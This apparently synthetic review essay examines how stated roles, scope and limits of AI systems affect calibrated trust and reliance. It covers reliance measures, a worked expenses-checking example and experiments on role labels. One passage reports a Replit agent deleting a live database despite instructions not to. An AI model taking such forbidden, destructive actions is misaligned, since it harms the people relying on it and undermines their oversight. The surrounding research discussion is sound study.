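# Explicit Role Definitions for AI and Calibrated Human Trust

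## Trust, reliance and role definitions: what the question asks

A role definition explicitly states which tasks an AI system covers, which rules it follows, what its limits are and who makes the final decision. A hospital might introduce a program as an assistant that sorts patients by urgency but does not diagnose them. A bank might tell its staff that a chatbot can look up lending rules but cannot approve a loan. People who write role definitions usually hope that users will trust the system about as much as it deserves, which researchers call calibrated trust. Evidence on whether this works comes from experiments with users, workplace studies, and decades of research on autopilots, control rooms and medical devices.

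The topic involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a stated role raises people's trust, whether it makes their reliance more accurate, so that they accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones, and whether the system keeps to the role. The answers can differ. A company could label a program an "expert legal assistant" and increase trust in it without changing its answers. A frank list of weaknesses might lower trust and improve decisions. A promise that a system never sends an email without approval does harm if the system sometimes sends one, because a user who believed the promise has probably stopped checking.

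### Trust, reliance and why more trust is not the goal

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that trust.

Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an output, checking it or rejecting it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, drawing on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because setting the machine up takes longer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the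 opposite case of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option available. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on language models to save time or reduce their workload. So a role definition could change how people feel about a system without changing what they do, or the reverse.

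Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of installing them.

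Greater trust is a poor target because raising trust helps only where people trust a system less than they should. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Schemmer and colleagues explain why many researchers nevertheless spent years trying to maximise acceptance of advice. The researchers often assumed the advice was perfect, and in other cases the adviser's owner wanted to sell something and had no interest in customers being able to tell good advice from bad. Neither is a good reason to maximise acceptance of a system that is better than its user on some cases and worse on others.

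A trusting temperament does not explain misplaced trust either. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust when a system's capability changes, but say this needs more study.

In their account, appropriate trust has three dimensions. *Calibration* in the narrow sense is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a system goes from excellent to dreadful and a user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions or moments instead of to the system as a whole. A user who is 75% confident in a system that is right 75% of the time is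 well calibrated on average, but if she is equally confident about every output, her confidence doesn't help her decide which ones to reject. "Calibrated trust" here covers both the overall match and the match from case to case.

A role definition is mostly an attempt at specificity. It tells the user that the system deserves trust for this function and less, or none, for that one. (Lee and See trace trust to what people know of a system's performance, process and purpose, and a stated role is chiefly information about purpose.)

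### What a role definition contains

Take an invented firm whose finance office uses a language model to check travel expenses. A full role definition might have these parts:

- **Label:** "Expenses assistant."
- **Scope:** It checks claims for domestic travel against the firm's travel policy.
- **Rules:** It cites the clause of the policy behind every objection, and it never contacts the claimant.
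- **Limits:** It often misreads receipts in foreign currencies.
- **Decision authority:** It recommends. A finance officer approves or refuses each claim.

Everyone sees the label, but it is the least informative part of a role definition. "Assistant" suggests a junior position but doesn't help the officer decide which recommendations to doubt. The scope and limits can help her do that because they identify kinds of claim. The rules differ in that she can often check whether the assistant followed them, such as by citing a clause, without knowing whether its recommendation is correct.

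How much the officer's trust matters depends on who has the authority to decide. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) distinguishes cooperation, where a person sees advice and may refuse it, from delegation, where the system acts and the person can only accept or reject the system as a whole. Delegation requires more trust. If the firm let the assistant pay claims by itself, the officer would have no recommendation to overrule and could only choose whether to use the assistant at all.

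The same definition can also appear both in a notice on the officer's screen and in the model's system prompt, the instructions that a deployer gives a language model before the user's first message. The two texts need not match. Rewriting the notice changes what the officer expects but has no effect on what the model does. If the deployer rewrites only the prompt, the model's behavior may change without the officer expecting anything different. An experiment that varies only the notice therefore gives no evidence on whether the system keeps to its role.

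Wischnewski and colleagues concede that their survey, like the studies in it, compares trust only with a system's capabilities. They mention an alternative from Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who call trust calibrated when it results from the system's trustworthiness with respect to some contract. A role definition can easily be read as such a contract. The expenses assistant's trustworthiness would then depend on both how often its recommendations are right and whether it leaves claimants alone.

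### How researchers measure calibration

Questionnaires are the oldest tool for measuring trust. Participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher averages the answers. Ratings are easy to collect and do measure an attitude, but they are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, explanations and evidence, people's reported reliance on the system had a correlation of .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

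A more demanding method compares trust ratings with the system's record. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. They collected trust ratings for the system and for each case, and measured how far these deviated from the system's actual performance. This comes close to the definition of calibration, but choosing a benchmark and a scale is difficult. Ventura and colleagues used both the system's overall accuracy and the accuracy each participant saw as benchmarks, along with measures that treat missed melanomas and false alarms differently. As for the scale, nobody knows what percentage of correct answers a trust rating of four out of five corresponds to, and Wischnewski and colleagues think that trust and capability cannot be compared directly.

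Measuring behaviour avoids the problem of scale, provided the researcher counts the right thing. The simplest count is how often a person's final answer matches the system's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. It rises whenever people accept more advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Counting acceptance separately for right and wrong advice is better, but Schemmer and colleagues found that this still doesn't distinguish people who judged correct advice well from those who already held the same view.

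To fix this, they ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice, and look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both. These cases give two ratios.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of all cases where they started wrong and the advice was correct.

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person resisted wrong advice, out of all cases where they started with the right answer and received wrong advice.

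RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Someone who accepts all the AI's advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who ignores all of it scores the reverse. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical ideal.

They tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the system's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had counted most towards it. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the system was wrong on half of them. Without the highlighted words, people switched to correct advice in 29.6% of the cases where they should have and resisted wrong advice in 71.9%. With them, switching rose to 38.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and resistance was about the same, at 69.5%. Average trust was nearly identical in the two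 groups, at 4.45 and 4.4 out of 7, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in switching.

The ratios also show trade-offs that a single score hides. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples were better at taking correct advice than people given explanations based on features alone, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people given no explanation. An overall score can also rise when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The score rose because people accepted more advice, and more of the advice was right than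 wrong.

Asking people for a first answer may change the reliance that the two-step procedure is meant to measure. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing it. If so, people in an ordinary office, who see the recommendation straight away, probably resist wrong advice less well than the experiments suggest.

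Wischnewski and colleagues give the fullest account of how unevenly researchers measure trust. Their survey, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, covers 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust in automated systems. Sixteen used the same established questionnaire. Others used one of about a dozen different scales or a single question written for the study, and some recorded only behaviour. A few measured brain activity or eye movements.

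The studies disagreed just as much on what counts as calibration. Most compared a group using a reliable system with a group using an unreliable one, and counted it as a success if the first group reported more trust. This shows that people can tell a good system from a bad one, but not whether they trust the bad one too much. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against this method. Other studies correlated trust with reliability, which is closer to the definition but can give a high score to people who overreact to every change. Eighteen papers compared what people did with what they should have done. In one of these, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some to an automated aid. The researchers worked out from the aid's reliability how many images it made sense to hand over, so that giving it 18 counted as over-trust and giving it 10 as under-trust.

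Their survey found no field studies. The experiments took place in laboratories or online, and only two concerned medicine. Where the papers identified their participants, most were students and paid online volunteers. The survey excluded many health papers because those aimed to raise trust regardless of the system's quality. Raees and Papangelis, whose review runs to the end of 2025, still found three competing conceptions of appropriate reliance in their 22 studies, 20 of which tested novices.

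All of these measures need a known right answer, which tasks involving hotel reviews and skin lesions have. A language model's output may be partly correct, or may concern taste or ethics, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is then harder to detect and may matter more. The clearest evidence on role definitions will therefore tend to come from the tasks least like open-ended conversation.

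### A worked example

An invented example illustrates what a scope statement can and cannot do for accuracy. Suppose the finance officer receives 100 claims. Seventy are for domestic travel, which the assistant's scope covers, and the assistant gives the right verdict on 90% of them. The other 30 are for foreign travel, which is outside its scope, and it is right on only 40% of those. The officer working alone is right on 65% of each kind.

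If she always follows the assistant, she gets 63 domestic and 12 foreign claims right, 75 in all. If she ignores it, she gets 65. If she follows it on domestic claims and trusts herself on foreign ones, she gets 63 plus 19.5, for a total of 82.5, which is more than either gets alone. The table adds two less tidy cases and gives the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, assuming that her mistakes and the assistant's are independent within each kind of claim.

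| What the officer does | Right out of 100 | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the assistant | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows it on a random half of claims | 70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always follows it | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it except on the half of foreign claims that she spots | 78.75 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Follows it on domestic claims only | 82.5 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

A general caution, such as a notice that said only "This assistant can make mistakes," might lead the officer to doubt a random half of the recommendations. She would then resist more wrong advice than someone who always follows it, but she would reach five fewer correct verdicts.

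She is right on 65% of claims of either kind, while the assistant is right on 40% of foreign claims and 90% of domestic ones. Each foreign claim she judges herself therefore gains her a quarter of a correct verdict on average, and each domestic claim loses her a quarter. She does better than blind acceptance only if she judges more foreign claims than domestic ones herself. Domestic claims are more than twice as common, so doubting both kinds at the same rate would leave her worse off. Even if she judged all 30 foreign claims herself, doing the same for 30 of the 70 domestic ones would cancel the gain.

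Schemmer and colleagues distinguish between random and systematic errors. If a system's errors follow no pattern that a person can detect, the most accurate policy is to always follow the system if it is better on average than the person, and never if it is worse. Judging case by case improves accuracy only when some errors are systematic. A scope statement is in effect a claim that some of the system's errors are systematic, along with a description of their pattern.

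The description can be wrong or go out of date. If a new version of the assistant were right on 70% of foreign claims, always following it would give 84 correct verdicts, compared with 82.5 for an officer who kept to the old scope. The firm might keep the restriction anyway, perhaps because it wants a person to be responsible for foreign payments, but accuracy would no longer be a reason to.

The firm's wording of the scope also matters, because the notice helps an officer only if she can tell which claims it covers. She can recognise a foreign claim at a glance from the currency on the receipt. Had the notice said "not for complicated claims", she would have had to judge complexity herself, possibly on the claims where her judgment is weakest. She might then spot half of the cases the firm had in mind and finish with 78.75, or do no better than chance and finish with 70. The assistant is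 equally accurate in each of these versions, and the statement of its scope is equally true.

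## Three views of what a stated role does for trust

Researchers disagree about how telling users an AI system's purpose and limits affects their trust. Some think it helps people rely on the system well, because they then know when it is likely to be right (the informing view). Others think it mostly persuades, raising or lowering people's trust without helping them tell the system's good answers from its bad ones (the persuasion view). Still others would put less effort into statements and more into behaviour, which engineers can measure, users can learn through practice and software can restrict (the track-record view). Most authors use more than one of these arguments, and Lee and See provide material for all three.

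### The informing view

Someone who holds this view has to accept four premises:

1. People often over-rely or under-rely on a system because they don't know when it is reliable.
2. The firm that builds or deploys the system knows something about this that users don't.
3. The firm can put it in terms that a user can apply to the case in front of her.
4. A user who has applied it will act on it.

Lee and See explain the psychology behind this by dividing what people can know about an automated system into three bases of trust. *Performance* is what the system does, including its past reliability. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why the designers made it and whether people are using it as intended. The officer in the invented finance office might know that the expenses assistant gets 90% of domestic claims right (performance), that it compares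 each receipt with the firm's written policy (process), and that the firm bought it for domestic travel (purpose).

A role definition mostly describes a system's purpose, but Lee and See argue that people infer one basis of trust from another. Someone who knows what the designers intended can guess how the system works, and from that how well it will perform. An officer who learns that the firm set the assistant up around its domestic policy can infer that it probably has no table of foreign meal allowances. She will then expect poor verdicts on foreign meals, even without accuracy figures. Lee and See expect a design that supports such inferences to produce more appropriate trust. They add that trust suffers when an inference conflicts with what the person later sees.

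Purpose matters most at the start, when a user has no record of the system's performance to go by but may well have a statement of what it is for. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust in its purpose. This reversed the expected order, in which people first watch a machine perform and only later develop faith in its purpose. Microsoft's 2019 *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a list of 18 recommendations for designers, opens with two for this early stage. Designers should make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it, including its limits and ideally its error rate.

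*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the account of trust that fits a role definition most closely. It argues that people always trust an AI system to keep some *contract*, which can be any behaviour they expect of it, written down or not. By its definition, a person trusts a system with respect to a contract if she believes the system can keep it and accepts that the system's actions could harm her. The contract may concern accuracy, privacy or the equal treatment of racial groups. It also depends on context, since a medical classifier may perform well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others. The paper quotes the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is sure his word processor will handle simple documents and just as sure that it will crash on long ones.

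Jacovi and colleagues begin their argument with a credit-scoring model that is no more accurate than a coin flip overall, but is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. A loan officer who learns which groups these are can rely on the model for them. Schemmer and colleagues make a similar point about systematic errors. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its average performance than on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

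They therefore advise developers to be explicit about the contracts their models keep, because users will otherwise assume contracts that the developers never offered. The finance officer might assume the assistant checks for duplicate claims, as a careful human colleague would, when its developers never intended it to.

Several conditions must hold for a notice to improve a decision. The statement has to be true and specific, and the officer has to read and understand it. She has to recognise when the claim in front of her falls outside the scope. Then she has to judge the claim herself or pass it to someone else, even though accepting the verdict would take one click.

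Small losses at each step multiply. Suppose that 80% of officers understand the notice, that they recognise 80% of foreign claims (a hotel abroad may bill in the home currency through a booking site), and that they act on 80% of those they recognise. The notice then affects only about half of the claims it was written for (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). With the figures from the worked example, the average officer would get just under 79 claims in 100 right, compared with 75 under blind acceptance and 82.5 with perfect use of the scope, so about half of the possible benefit is lost.

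Lee and See also offer a reason to disclose faults besides helping people avoid them. In the studies they review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. People who expected perfect performance sometimes stopped using a system when it made mistakes. So if a firm hides the assistant's trouble with foreign receipts for fear of putting officers off, more of them may stop using it later.

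The persuasion view's best reply is that an officer may still fail at the last two steps, recognising the case and acting on it. Lee and See themselves warn that making information available won't ensure appropriate trust, because people don't take it in by reasoning alone. An officer could understand the notice, pass a quiz on it, and still accept a fluent, confident verdict on a foreign claim. Or she might conclude from the notice's precision that the firm has the whole system under control, and check domestic claims less carefully than she should.

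People who base trust on track record see a weak point in the requirement that the statement be true, because the officer can't tell from reading a notice whether it is accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several failures by AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions as well as answering questions. In one, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A promise that the assistant never deletes live data would have been false, even though it was specific and easy to understand.

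### The persuasion view

Lee and See say that, besides reasoning about a system, people form trust by the category it seems to belong to and by how it makes them feel. Feeling has the most influence in their model, where emotion affects reasoning more than reasoning affects emotion. Category matters because it spares people the work of assessing individuals. People trust an engineer they have never met, regardless of that engineer's own ability, because engineers are educated and regulated.

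Now suppose a firm introduces a program as a "tax adviser". A human tax adviser may have passed exams, and may lose clients or face a lawsuit after giving bad advice. None of this applies to the program, but a customer who sees the title may give it the trust that those arrangements earned for people. The role borrows authority from the human job. The premises behind this view are:

1. Most users can't check an AI system's answers, or don't have the time, so they judge it by cues.
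2. The strongest cues, such as fluent prose and a confident tone, have little to do with accuracy.
3. A stated role is another cue of this kind.
4. Such cues raise or lower trust in the system as a whole, both where it is right and where it is wrong.

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) makes the fullest case for the importance of cues. It contrasts chatbots with factory automation, where operators learn a machine's scope and limits through formal training and set procedures, and come to trust it gradually as they see how it performs. Chatbots work in areas where people are used to getting advice from other people, so users apply the same habits to them. They mistake the appearance of knowledge for correctness, attribute intentions to the program, and infer one good quality, such as competence, from another, such as politeness.

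Gulati and Oliver think four things drive trust in chatbots: fluent and coherent language, a human-like presence, quick and consistent responses, and ease of use combined with apparent usefulness. None of these is a record of accuracy. They also speculate that companies may leave faces off their chatbots because users confide more in something that doesn't seem to be looking at them. This suggests they think trust can depend on cues that users would not give as reasons for it.

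Two findings that Lee and See cite suggest that a statement needs little content to have an effect. In one, people thought that a television set presented as a specialist, showing only news, for instance, provided better content than a general one. In the other, people had become slow to respond to warnings after a run of false alarms, and gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown. If false statements can change behaviour, a change in behaviour after a true statement doesn't show that people learned anything from it.

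Gulati and Oliver object specifically to the role name "assistant", because a human assistant works for the person who asks for help, while a chatbot's objectives come from the company that deploys it, which may want longer conversations, more data or more sales. They propose that people think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople. "Salesperson" is also a role label, and they chose it to make people warier. Their proposal therefore assumes that a label can change trust in a useful way, at least when it describes the system's incentives correctly.

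Krook (2025) makes a legal version of the persuasion argument in *Manipulation and the AI Act*. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties that depend on a system's risk. Krook notes that the Act has not so far classed chatbots as high-risk, so their providers mostly face lighter transparency duties, chiefly to tell users they are dealing with an AI. He writes mainly about therapy chatbots and argues that this isn't enough, because people form close attachments to programs they know to be programs. His oldest example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that repeated parts of what users typed back to them. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled at how deeply people became involved with it. Krook also makes the stronger claim that growing evidence suggests transparency labels can deepen a user's trust.

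A disclosure meant to put people on guard could raise their trust instead, plausibly because they take candour as a sign of good character. A company that admits its chatbot is a machine seems honest, and users extend that impression to the chatbot's answers, which the admission doesn't cover. This would be the same habit that Gulati and Oliver describe, of treating one good quality as evidence of another.

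Gulati and Oliver, however, expect some disclosures to have the opposite effect. They argue that stating a chatbot's limitations, biases or error rates could reduce the illusion of competence, so that a system meeting the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI might win less trust than one that failed them. The two arguments are compatible if the content of a disclosure matters. An error rate for a type of question can help a user judge a particular answer, whereas "You are talking to an AI" cannot. But this explanation accepts much of the informing view. Krook's argument is strongest against bare labels and extends to a full role definition only by analogy.

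A defender of the informing view would add that disclosing limits has worked if it reduces an illusion of competence. Most of the persuasion view's examples also involve uninformative cues, such as good prose. The engineer example can even support the informing view, since trusting engineers as a category is sensible when they must pass exams and answer to regulators. On this reasoning, the remedy for borrowed authority is to back the AI's role with a safeguard, such as independent testing or legal liability, and then to say what the safeguard is.

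Defenders of the track-record view can reply that first impressions give way to experience. Lee and See report that trust falls after faults, that a system's worst behaviour influences trust the most, and that operators lose trust in the controller that failed while still trusting similar ones that work independently. Evidently, people who see errors can look past cues. This reply is good for the simulated industrial plants in some of the studies Lee and See cite, where operators could see the results of a fault. It is weaker for a chatbot that answers legal questions, because the user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

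### The track-record view

Because a notice leaves the system as it was, people who hold the track-record view think that the system's behaviour should come first. Their premises are:

1. A system can change while the statement about it stays the same, and it can break a rule that its maker stated in good faith.
2. Testers can measure behaviour, including how well a system keeps to rules, before anyone depends on it.
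3. Users learn where a system fails by using it and finding out how each case turned out.
4. Where a rule matters enough, engineers can often make it impossible to break.

The concept of warranted trust connects these views. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness caused it and *unwarranted* if something else did, such as an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the interface doesn't make the model accurate. If the model got worse, someone who trusted the system because of its results would stop trusting it, while someone who trusted it because of its interface would not.

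To test for warranted trust under this definition, a researcher measures people's trust, changes how trustworthy the system is, and measures trust again. The researcher might handicap the system or replace it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

By this test, a role definition can support warranted trust, but only if somebody keeps its wording consistent with the model's behaviour. If the firm quietly installs a worse model and leaves the notice unchanged, an officer whose trust came from the notice will trust the assistant as much as before. Her trust was therefore unwarranted, even if the notice was accurate when she read it. If the firm instead retests the model every month and updates the notice to match, her trust will change with the model's quality because the notice does.

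Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as trust between people, and say that whether such trust is warranted is not a well-defined question in their theory. An officer who believes the notice because she trusts the firm is partly trusting people, so their theory covers only part of what a role definition does.

Warranted trust also differs from calibrated trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that appropriate trust need not be warranted. A person can trust a system the right amount for a bad reason, such as liking its logo, but then her trust won't change when the system does. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses the same scheme and acknowledges that it may be over-simplified because it misses much of how trust works among people.

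Measurement is the most developed part of the track-record view. Rabanser and colleagues argue that average accuracy is not enough to judge an agent, because it doesn't separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often at random. They propose twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car making, where engineers treat reliability as having several parts. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety is how often and how seriously it violates constraints. They present these as independent of capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one very reliable within its limits.

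One of the consistency metrics bears directly on role definitions. Testers run the agent several times on each task and record the share of successes, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two expenses assistants could both be right 90% of the time and still score differently. If one always gets the same nine claims in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong, every claim scores 1. If the other has a 90% chance of being right on any claim, every claim scores 0.64. A scope statement could describe the first assistant's errors if the claims it gets wrong have something in common that an officer can see, but it could not describe the second assistant's errors.

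Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good on average. Instead, they treat safety as a separate, hard constraint, which any decline in the safety metrics violates. One of those metrics is compliance, the share of tasks that the agent completes without violating a list of constraints, which is close to a measure of whether it keeps to its role.

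Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a system's test record as, in essence, trust in the evaluation. Test results justify trust only if the test cases resemble those users will bring and the measurements capture the contract users care about. If the firm tests its assistant on last year's domestic claims, the results are weak evidence of how it will handle foreign ones.

Practice gives a user evidence about her own cases, which a general test can't do. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026), citing work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explains that people can learn an AI's *error boundary*, the conditions under which it fails, only if they get feedback about the right answer. An officer who hears from the auditors which of her approvals were mistaken will gradually learn where the assistant goes wrong, including in cases its makers never listed.

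Technical limits remove the need for some of this learning. If the assistant has no access to the firm's email system, it can't email a claimant, whatever its instructions. The officer then runs no risk on that point and so, by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, needs no trust. But such limits apply far more easily to actions than to judgments, since no permission setting will stop the assistant from misreading a receipt.

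The informing view's best reply is that a track record depends on statements made before and after it is compiled. Compliance has no meaning until somebody has written the list of constraints, which is a large part of a role definition. Somebody must then present the results to users in words and figures, as Microsoft's guideline about how well a system works recommends. Lee and See advise designers to show both the automation's past performance and its purpose and range of applications.

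Learning from experience also depends on initial trust. Lee and See point out that people who distrust a system tend not to use it, and so see little of what it can do. A small difference in initial trust between two operators may therefore grow, as one relies on the automation and comes to trust it more while the other works by hand and never learns what it can do. Operators also watch a highly trusted system less closely, so their trust can keep growing while occasional faults go unnoticed. An accurate statement of the system's role on the first day could help both kinds of user.

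On the persuasion view, though, a measured record can also serve as a cue. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. A badge announcing good results on twelve reliability metrics might impress people in much the same way, even people who couldn't name one of the metrics. Personal experience can mislead too. Gulati and Oliver think people trust chatbots partly because they get quick answers with little effort. Someone who never learns which answers were wrong will count nearly all of them as successes.

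The hardest case for learning from experience is the "twin agent" that Andersson and Elmqvist describe, a program that represents an absent colleague's knowledge and views. If its answer seems doubtful, the listener can't tell whether the program has misunderstood the colleague, she doesn't know what the colleague thinks, or the language model has made something up. Because she can't check the answer against the colleague's real views, practice teaches her little. Their analysis comes from design discussions, not a user study, but it also shows a limit of the informing view. Even if a badge identifies the speaker as a twin agent, the listener doesn't know which answers repeat something the colleague wrote and which the program inferred. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest showing the source of each answer instead.

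### Where the three views part

The persuasion view holds only if role labels change how much people rely on a system. If people follow the same advice equally often whether it comes from an "expert" or an "assistant", the label isn't giving the system much authority. The informing view depends little on this effect, because it is about scope and limits. On the track-record view, any effect of the label should shrink as people see the system's results.

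The central claim of the informing view is that stated limits make reliance more accurate. On the persuasion view, a notice will only make people warier, so they will reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. A general caution might well do that, as in the worked example, so the fairest test of the informing view is a notice that describes cases people can recognise.

Only tests of the systems themselves can show whether agents keep to their stated roles. If agents almost always keep to their rules, accurate statements are easy to write and the track-record view is much less urgent. If agents often break them, a notice does more harm the more people believe it. The informing view therefore depends on how reliably agents are engineered to follow their rules, which its supporters can't establish by writing better notices.

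**Does any of this hold for professionals at work?** Professionals could differ in either direction. A professional knows the field and may be quicker to recognise a case outside the system's scope, but she may also be used to trusting machines. Lee and See report that pilots, who were accustomed to automation, relied on it more than students did. Feedback also varies by job. A machinist can measure a badly cut part the same day, while a finance officer may never hear about a claim she wrongly approved. Gossip and reputation shape trust before anyone has used a system, and Andersson and Elmqvist note that doubting a colleague's AI stand-in may feel like doubting the colleague. Lee and See caution that when trust grows out of long experience, procedures and dealings with other people, laboratory findings may not carry over to real workplaces.

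## Whether role labels and capability claims change how people rely on AI

If the persuasion view is right, people will rely more on the same system when it has a grander label. Researchers test this by describing an identical system differently to several groups and comparing the results. They have to keep the system prompt the same for every group, since changing it can change the answers. A description might affect how people rate the system, how they work with it, or how good the work is, but most of the evidence is about ratings.

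In an early experiment of this kind, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues compared a chatbot to a person, such as a toddler, a wry teenager or an experienced butler, before 260 people talked to it. Human operators secretly wrote the replies without knowing which comparison each user had read. People who expected little competence rated the chatbot better afterwards than people who expected a lot. In a further study, however, people deciding whether to try a system preferred one that sounded competent and warm. Labels that suggest high competence may therefore attract users but later disappoint them.

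Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told people that a chatbot had caring, neutral or manipulative motives, then had everyone use the same chatbot. Of those told that it was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those told that it was neutral and 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People seem to accept favorable claims about an AI more readily than unfavorable ones, which matters to a firm that wants to include faults in its AI's role definition. Those who thought the chatbot was caring also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. That link is weaker evidence of an effect, because people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to believe the caring description and to rate the chatbot highly.

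### Ratings before and after use

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) followed 162 American online workers from their first impression of a model to the finished work. Each person used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Before starting, they read a page that introduced a model from the same company. The page gave that model's name and release year, and showed its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity beside those of the company's other models.

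A third of the participants read a page describing the model they were about to use. Another third read about a better model than the one they got ("oversold"), and the rest read about a worse one ("undersold"). Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the page before going on. They then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks with the chatbot. They recreated a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases for sets of letters such as "YOLD".

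The table shows each group's ratings after reading the page but before using the chatbot. It also shows how closely the phrases people submitted in the letters task matched the chatbot's wording, where 1 means an exact copy.

| Group | Models they actually used | Usefulness and ease (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) | Match with chatbot's wording (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 36 weakest, 18 middle | 4.21 | 5.46 | 0.32 |
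| Matched | 18 of each | 4.05 | 5.33 | 0.15 |
| Undersold | 18 middle, 36 strongest | 3.96 | 4.79 | 0.17 |

The page lowered expectations more than it raised them. The undersold group rated their model as clearly less intelligent than the matched group rated theirs. The oversold group's ratings were only slightly higher than the matched group's, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People who used chatbots often, or felt comfortable with them, were as susceptible to the page's influence as everyone else.

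After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them. The further the description was from the truth, the more people's ratings moved, even after controlling for which model each person had used. This supports the track-record view, since people corrected a false introduction by using the product. However, Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, and they conclude that the ratings still partly reflected the introduction. They give full averages for the ratings before use, but mainly report how far each group's ratings moved afterward, so it is unclear how much of the gap remained.

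Khadpe and colleagues found that the order reversed after use, with the humbler label ahead. The two results are compatible. In both, people seem to have judged the AI against their expectations, so the same performance looked worse to those who had expected more. This effect outweighed any advantage of the grander label in the 2020 experiment, but only reduced it in the 2026 experiment. The results might differ because a human operated the earlier chatbot, or because the two teams asked different questions.

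Morabito and colleagues also found that people's ratings tended to rise if they said the model had met their expectations or if they had become more confident in their ability to do the tasks with it. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure went with a rise of between 0.36 and 0.50 standard deviations in the ratings. The quality of a person's work did not predict changes in their ratings.

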